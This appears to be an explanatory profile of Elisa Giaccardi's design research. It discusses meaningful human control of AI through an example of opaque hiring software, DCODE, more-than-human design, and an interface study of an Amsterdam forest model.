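One of its two examples is a hiring system. Applicants record video answers to set questions, and software scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The software learned this from interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the system lists those who pass. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody gets an explanation. The employer wants to save money and believes the software will discriminate less than people do.

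The four properties apply to this case as follows:

1. **The system has an explicit moral domain and stays inside it.** Car makers already specify the roads and conditions in which an automated vehicle can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what a system ought to do. In hiring, the employer may want less discrimination or more applicants, while applicants want a say in how they present themselves. The team has to bring such conflicts into the open, and may decide that AI has no place in the process.
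2. **People and the AI have compatible pictures of the task.** Here the main issue is what "competence" means. Teamwork and creativity mean different things in different jobs, so applicants, employer and software need to work with the same meaning.
3. **People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who has the final say but merely signs off the software's list has authority without the ability to use it well. Applicants cannot represent themselves properly if they get no feedback.
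4. **Explicit links connect the system's actions to people who know they are responsible.** Whoever makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they will answer for it, and others should be able to work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it. In the hiring case, explanations of scores should connect what an applicant did in the interview to what the job requires. They could also expose a mismatch between the software's idea of competence and the employer's.

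The hiring system does badly by these standards, so it illustrates them well but is an easy test of them. The authors developed the properties by generating and grouping ideas across their disciplines, and they apply them to scenarios, not to a working product. They consider all four necessary but not sufficient, and they leave open how much of each is enough. They also point out that people can knowingly use a well-controlled system for unethical ends. For example, an employer who fully understood the software could still set it to reject people unfairly.

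The third property is the most practical because a company can check, before anything goes wrong, whether the manager has the time, information and training to overrule a score. The authors acknowledge that the fourth is harder to satisfy when many people and pieces of technology contribute to one result.

The concept has spread well beyond weapons, but Liu and Xu found in 2025 that it remained mainly an academic construct, with no universally accepted definition and no place in international humanitarian law. Most parties support the goal but disagree about how to reach it. The work continued at Delft after Giaccardi's time as coordinator. TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) reports that a dedicated centre opened on 1 October 2024 under David Abbink, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and Arkady Zgonnikov, three of her co-authors on the paper.

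### Who answers for a participant?

Giaccardi's two positions may not be compatible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call responsibility "a human-only quality" and want to trace every consequence back to human decisions. Giaccardi and Redström doubt approaches that assume only humans make and use things, and they think demands for full transparency, explainability and trustworthiness often rest on that assumption.

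Calling a machine a participant could also give its owner an excuse. Giaccardi and Redström describe Facebook's curatorial algorithms as "things that make people". A company could use such language to blame the algorithms for harm, even though its staff built them and its managers decided their purpose.

Giaccardi's best reply, in the 2020 article, is that treating a system as a passive tool hides its actions, and people can't answer for actions that nobody has noticed. She and Redström also want designers to make the decisions that pass from everyday life to developers "explicit and contestable". For example, a smart thermostat would show its designers' assumptions to residents and let them object. This makes human decisions easier to find, which the tracing condition also requires.

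Giaccardi, Redström and Nicenboim (2025) later give a different reply in *The making(s) of more-than-human design*, the introduction to a journal issue. They write that designers need to re-evaluate the idea of responsibility, and they quote two contributors, Fuchsberger and Frauenberger, who hold that responsibility is shared and not divided into portions, so that "no actor, human or not, can withdraw" from it. On this view, a company could not reduce its responsibility by blaming the algorithm. But machines would also share responsibility, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues rule out. A machine cannot pay compensation or lose its job, so in practice its part would fall to a person or to nobody.

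The two positions fit together best if machines can act but only people can be responsible for what happens. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take this view when they give AI systems ability and authority but no responsibility. Kuijer and Giaccardi came close to it when they left people to judge what is appropriate. Giaccardi does not reconcile the positions this way in any of these texts, so this reading is an inference.

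A disagreement about responsibility remains. Borrowing from the philosopher Karen Barad, Giaccardi and Redström redefine responsibility as the ability to respond, and say that it is not about "locating right response". This definition may help a design team that is still deciding whom its system affects and how they could object. But a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know who set the pass mark and who chose the training data. The tracing condition is the better guide for that purpose, and proponents of more-than-human design have to accept it or offer another way to identify the people who made those choices.

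### Explaining AI through misunderstandings

Giaccardi and Redström developed their ideas about explanation with Iohanna Nicenboim, who had worked with Giaccardi on Resourceful Ageing and whose doctorate they supervised. Their conference paper *From explanations to shared understandings of AI* proposes that people come to understand an AI system by living with it. It recommends that designers look across AI, beyond the single device, and expose its failures.

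In *Conversation Starters* (2023), Nicenboim, Venkat and colleagues, including Giaccardi and Redström, tried out the second strategy. They made interactive prototypes, along with fictional objects and scenarios about conversational agents. According to a project page of the same name from 4TU.Design United, a Dutch design research network, fixed technical explanations often don't work in everyday life and make the user a passive recipient. But if an assistant misunderstands a request, the user learns something about what it can and cannot do. The team used growing things as a metaphor and imagined people caring for an agent, experimenting with it, repairing it and sharing it.

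This is a sensible way to learn about a voice assistant, which people use often and whose mistakes usually do little harm. It would work poorly for the hiring software, because an applicant who gets one score cannot experiment. Nicenboim's project page makes a similar distinction, accepting that explainable outputs are important for accountability in law and medicine. The prototypes show designers what another kind of explanation might be like. To find out whether the prototypes help people understand AI better, researchers would need to compare them with ordinary explanations.

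### DCODE

From January 2021 to December 2024, Giaccardi coordinated DCODE ("Fundamentals of Design Competence for Our Digital Future"), which gave her a much larger group in which to develop these ideas. The European Union funded it through its Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme for training researchers. Design Informatics, the Edinburgh institute that took part, gives the budget as €4 million on its *DCODE* page. The partners were Philips and seven higher education institutions: TU Delft, Umeå, Edinburgh, Copenhagen, Aarhus, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and the Transport and Telecommunication Institute in Riga. Redström and Speed both took part.

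The network recruited 15 doctoral researchers, ten of them women, from 314 applicants in 53 countries, according to TU Delft's *DCODE welcomes 15 PhD fellows this summer* (2021). They came from design, engineering, anthropology, law and other fields. Besides writing their own theses, they worked in "prototeams", small mixed groups that took on problems from companies, governments and civil organisations and tried out jobs that designers might do in future.

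Their subjects included data governance, business models and interaction with decentralised systems. Some of the work was closely related to human control. Jacob Browne, based at Philips and Delft, studied trust in medical AI. In MCAA Magazine's *Training across disciplines for a new digital design paradigm that is responsible* (2022), he explains that clinicians won't use a good system they distrust, but may follow a system they trust too much even when it is wrong. A clinician who trusts a system too much resembles the manager who signs off the hiring list.

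The network's official aims were more conventional than Giaccardi's theory. *Training designers into decoding digital futures*, its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, states the objective of preparing researchers for the "human-centric design" of products and services that use AI. Only months earlier, Giaccardi and Redström had argued that human-centred design was reaching its limits. The two positions are compatible if "human-centric" means serving people's interests, which Giaccardi and Redström also wanted design to do.

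The final report, CORDIS's *Fundamentals of Design Competence for Our Digital Future*, lists 63 peer-reviewed publications (53 conference papers and ten journal articles), 50 workshops, 23 design experiments and exhibitions, and seven summer and winter schools. An open-access book, *Rethink Design: A Vocabulary for Designing with AI*, had more than 1,800 downloads, and a five-part podcast reached 217 listeners. More than 200 people came to the closing event in Amsterdam.

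By the end of the project, one of the 15 researchers had graduated, three more had submitted their theses, and all four had found jobs. Few had finished their doctorates partly because they had started only in the summer of 2021 and the funding period ended three and a half years later.

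## What has she done since moving to the Politecnico di Milano?

Giaccardi has been a full professor in the Department of Design at the Politecnico di Milano since 2024. In *More than human design*, a short text on the department's website introducing her work, she writes that she came to the Politecnico after 25 years of working abroad, the last twelve at TU Delft. Her title changed with the move, from Professor in Post-industrial Design to Professor in More-than-human Design.

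Giaccardi's Politecnico di Milano staff profile, *Giaccardi Elisa*, lists a Chancellor's Research Grant from the university among her awards but doesn't give its amount or purpose. In 2024, Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and International Cooperation made her an Ambassador of Italian Design in the World, and InspiringFifty Italy put her on its list of the 50 most influential women in technology in the country. EQL:HER runs InspiringFifty to draw attention to women in science and technology, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Elisa Giaccardi was named one of the 50 most influential women*.

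### The Design Intelligences Institute

In Milan, Giaccardi coordinates the Design Intelligences Institute, a research group that she describes as an international collective. It aims to bring together human, artificial and natural intelligences to deal with environmental and social problems. IT:U's *Design Intelligences* explains this at the greatest length. The group treats intelligence as spread across bodies, environments, infrastructures and species, and as arising when these interact, whereas researchers often treat it as an ability of one mind or as a property of a computer program that engineers can optimise.

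Design is relevant because interfaces and materials affect how different intelligences interact. For example, a gardener who waters by a moisture sensor responds only to the part of the plant's condition that the sensor measures. But such a broad definition makes it hard to say what is not intelligent, or what a researcher would have to observe to conclude that a forest has no intelligence.

The group calls itself "multispecies, multiagent, and multisite". "Multispecies" must describe its subject and outlook rather than its members. "Multisite" refers to its extension into Computational X, a doctoral programme at IT:U, the Interdisciplinary Transformation University in Austria. Giaccardi is Fellow Professor of Design Intelligences there and helps develop its teaching and research on more-than-human design and AI.

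According to her IT:U profile, Giaccardi edits a new book series, Palgrave Studies in More-than-human Design. She is also an associate editor of the journal *Human-Computer Interaction*.

### The lab course and the Venice lagoon

Giaccardi runs a course called the More Than Human AI lab for students of digital and interaction design. The students use AI as a creative tool, examine it critically, and treat it as a collaborator in designing ecosystems that can renew themselves. They are expected to consider the perspectives of plants, animals, fungi and bacteria in their designs.

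Her example of this approach is Ripples, a student project about the loss of biodiversity in the Venice lagoon. The students designed an interface to help people perceive the lagoon more intuitively and notice molluscs and aquatic plants they would normally overlook. Giaccardi hopes it will connect people with the rhythms of soil and water. Giulia Jiangxian Zhu, Zixin Mou and others, including Giaccardi, published a paper about the project in the companion volume of a 2025 design conference. The paper's subtitle refers to "tangible and embodied interaction", in which people use their hands and bodies instead of only looking at a screen.

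Giaccardi writes that the interface gives voice to these species. People decide what that voice will be, as they did when actors spoke for scooters in Taipei. A mistake matters more here, because a designer who misjudges a mollusc's needs could lead visitors to care about the wrong threat. Ripples can draw attention to the lagoon without establishing what its species need, but a policy for protecting it would also need biologists.

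### From connected objects to ecosystems

Giaccardi became interested in other species before Milan, while working on living artefacts at Delft. IT:U's *Publications*, a list of her work, includes papers from 2022 to 2024 with Jiwei Zhou, Elvin Karana and others on digital tools for designing with organisms and on caring for cyanobacteria at home. Unlike a jar of microbes, the forest and the lagoon are not household objects with an owner, and nobody designed them.

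She also continues to work on her earlier subject. In 2025 she and van Beek published another article on households with heat pumps, this time about how residents improvise and how suppliers respond. Her reasoning has stayed much the same. She argued at Delft that designers who thought only of the user missed the other things around a product, and she now argues that thinking only of people makes designers miss the other species around them. She says climate change is hard for people to perceive because it happens on scales of time and space that they cannot sense directly, so she looks for technology that could make those scales easier to grasp.

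### Diffractive interfaces

In *Diffractive Interfaces*, Giaccardi, Nam and Nicenboim (2025) studied an agent-based model that the municipality of Amsterdam uses to help manage the trees in Vliegenbos, the city's oldest urban forest. Such a model simulates trees and other elements as "agents" with set properties and behaviour, and planners can run it forward to compare ways of planting and caring for trees. Giaccardi and her co-authors examined what the model leaves out and designed other ways for people to explore its results. The work grew out of Seowoo Nam's 2023 master's thesis at Delft and drew on the model, the city's tree data and fieldwork in the forest.

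The model runs in one-year steps. It uses frost-free days and the months when trees are in leaf to calculate benefits to the city, such as carbon storage and water retention. Each tree has a position on a grid and is described by species, height, condition and trunk diameter at breast height. The model also represents soil and sunlight as numbers. Laser scans from space measure the height of the canopy but not the roots. The fieldwork, by contrast, showed animals following daily cycles, undergrowth changing with the seasons, and visitors and wildlife moving in patterns that the grid does not represent.

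Giaccardi and her co-authors use two terms from Karen Barad to describe the difference. An "agential cut" is the boundary that a way of measuring creates between the thing it measures and everything else. For example, a yearly time step is a cut that shows a tree's growth but not a week of blossom. "Diffraction" means comparing what different cuts show instead of looking for a single picture that mirrors the forest.

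To find other cuts, the team considered the forest through what it calls more-than-human bodies, which shape their surroundings, sense them and are shaped by them. An earthworm lives briefly, but its tunnels can carry water and air for decades. In Dutch elm disease, certain bark beetles carry the spores of a fungus into the tree, and the fungus then blocks the tree's water supply. Many other pairings of beetle and fungus don't cause this harm, so a model that lists each organism with fixed attributes will miss a danger that exists only in the combination. The team also treats spring as a body, because flowers, insects and migratory birds have to arrive in the right order.

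From these examples, the team designed three interface concepts for the simulation data:

- **Time.** Users choose several species and build a timeline from their lifespans and seasons, so that a year no longer has to be the basic unit. Coloured bars show how long each species lives.
- **Space.** Users move between a view of the whole forest, a view of a group and a view of one species. They can draw a shape around several organisms to treat them as a community, and the lines between its members show how well balanced it is.
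- **Agency.** Users lay different kinds of data over one another and follow events between organisms. An exclamation mark stands for a warning and sparkles for an interaction that benefits both sides. A chart shows which species provide water, nourish the soil, pollinate or spread disease.

The Amsterdam designs give some idea of the "handles" for understanding a system that Giaccardi and Redström called for in 2020. A planner who can switch from years to the life of a bird is more likely to notice that someone chose the yearly step. The designs offer less help with adjusting the model itself, and Giaccardi and colleagues acknowledge that its structure still constrains their interfaces.

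The model represents trees, environmental conditions and management, so a working timeline of worms and birds would need observations from another source. If designers filled the gap with plausible guesses, users could mistake the animation for evidence. Someone also has to decide whether an event such as a fallen tree gets a warning or sparkles, since it is a loss to a planner counting stored carbon but provides a home for a beetle.

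The team learned that its theory could lead to specific features, and that users need some structure to make sense of the data, but too much structure can make them miss unexpected connections. It consulted a city planner, an urban ecologist and a civic activist, and held a scenario-based expert review. None of the interfaces is fully functional, and the authors call their practical implications "suggestive rather than demonstrable". They have a good criticism of one model and some promising designs, but they don't yet know whether using the interfaces would change how anyone manages a forest.

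### Control, data and AI

Giaccardi described her outlook more personally in *Design After Extraction*, a keynote for the Creativity and Cognition conference in June 2025. In the one-paragraph abstract, she writes that "our instinct for control only exacerbates complexity" (Giaccardi, 2025). She prefers to see design as "humble and adaptive attunement" instead of a tool for carrying out people's intentions. She thinks technology should serve people's needs and also help them connect with scales and sensibilities other than their own.

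The abstract states a position without arguing for it. That position seems to conflict with the paper on meaningful human control that she co-wrote a few years earlier, though the two are compatible if they concern different kinds of control. For example, a city could let a forest grow more freely and still require a named official to be accountable for the software it uses there.

She had given another keynote that May at ReShape, a forum on AI in art and design in Schwäbisch Gmünd, Germany. The Design Intelligences Institute's *AI and the More-than-human Turn* (2025) lists her as a speaker alongside her former Delft colleagues Lupetti and Nicenboim and speakers from Google DeepMind, Figma and Mistral AI. In 2026 she published *Co-speculating with AI: From prompts to practices* with Lupetti, Zhu, the design researcher Joseph Lindley and others.

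She took her work on data further that June, when she and four colleagues introduced a group of papers at the Design Research Society's conference in Edinburgh. In *More-than-human data practices*, Giaccardi, Lenzi and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should see data as a product of relations among people, instruments and other living things, rather than as a detached picture of the world. In one of the papers, Gonzalez Quintero and Offenhuber describe putting an underwater sound recorder in the Charles River in Boston, where organisms settled on it. An engineer would normally clean the device, but these researchers treated the organisms as part of what they could learn about the river.

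The editors say that they don't reject computation or analysis, though they write that the papers "do not argue for better data", meaning more complete or accurate data of the usual kind. This reasonably describes what the authors chose to study, but it would be poor advice to a conservation agency. Somebody has to count the molluscs in a lagoon to find out whether they are recovering, and a more accurate count helps to protect them.

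### Taking stock of the field

Giaccardi, Redström and Nicenboim edited a special issue of *Human-Computer Interaction* on more-than-human design. In their introduction, published online in 2024 and in the 2025 volume, they arrange ten papers around five questions: how people are entangled with other things, whom or what designers should include, how to represent them, how materials come to matter, and what design is for in a world that humans share.

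The editors extend the 2020 article's point about machines to other species, which they think can also participate without having rights. In their view, including these species may mainly mean acknowledging that they already affect the world. Giaccardi returned to the subject with Stanislav Roudavski and Martín Tironi in *Participation and the Troubles with Intelligence* (2026), a six-page paper that is the first in the group on AI in the proceedings of that year's Participatory Design Conference in Milan.

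The editors acknowledge that the field may be "merely stating already familiar matters in new ways", and say the question of whether it is a new paradigm is "better saved for later". They also concede that ideas such as entanglement may give designers a different approach to problems without letting them tackle any that were previously out of reach. Their main answer is that concepts change when designers use them, so it is too early to judge.

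Two of the ten papers suggest how one might judge whether the posthumanist approach adds something. Özçetin and Wiltse study the terms of service for connected devices, and they want designs that expose the network behind a device and let people act on it. A consumer lawyer could want much the same without any posthumanist theory. Wilde and Lenskjold ran design workshops about people's relations with their gut microbes, and found that digestion did not fit a workshop's schedule. They propose kits that people could use to experiment on themselves over a longer period. Here, attention to microbes changed the method, which is better evidence that the approach adds something.

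The people taking stock of the field are committed participants in it. Giaccardi co-wrote one of the ten papers and Nicenboim another. The editors chose to discuss directions of research instead of results, which is fair for a young field, but a sceptic would still ask what the research has achieved.

### A practice in crisis?

Laura Forlano, a design researcher now at Northeastern University, had already asked in 2016 how such design could get beyond "niche academic conversations". At a 2022 panel on human-computer interaction, Coskun and colleagues, including Forlano and Giaccardi, said that the theory was in place and the challenge was now to connect it to practice. In *More-than-human Design in Practice* (2024), Nicenboim, Lindley and colleagues, again including Giaccardi, wrote that a practical turn "is yet to materialize".

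Barendregt, Bekker and colleagues questioned more-than-human design most bluntly in 2025, when they titled a workshop at a conference on computing and crisis in Aarhus, Denmark, *The Future of More-Than-Human Design: A Computing Practice in Crisis?* The wording partly reflects the conference theme. IT:U lists the text among Giaccardi's publications, so she was one of those colleagues.

These doubts about usefulness come largely from people who want the approach to succeed. In the special issue, Nicenboim, Oogjes and colleagues raise a different worry, that researchers often leave it unclear what they mean by "decentering" the human, including who or what they put in the centre instead. Lindley and colleagues, by contrast, recommend moving back and forth between theories within one project and not dwelling on inconsistencies. That may help a designer get started, but it makes it harder for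 anyone else to say when the theory has failed.

Nicenboim and colleagues respond to the charge of impracticality by pointing to what designers already do. They introduce sixteen papers on subjects including a music festival stage, gulls in the port of Rotterdam and van Beek's conceptual smart thermostats. They also argue that designers produce theory by making things, so the gap between theory and practice is smaller than critics suppose. The examples support this within research. They are a weaker answer to Forlano, who was asking about life outside universities and whether a firm or a city would pay for such work.

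In the 2026 editorial, Giaccardi and her colleagues write that more-than-human perspectives "have yet to translate into scalable practices" in fields such as data science and interaction design, and that moving from critique to design remains difficult. The Amsterdam forest would be a good place to try putting them into practice, since the city already has a model, tree data and people whose job is to decide what to plant.
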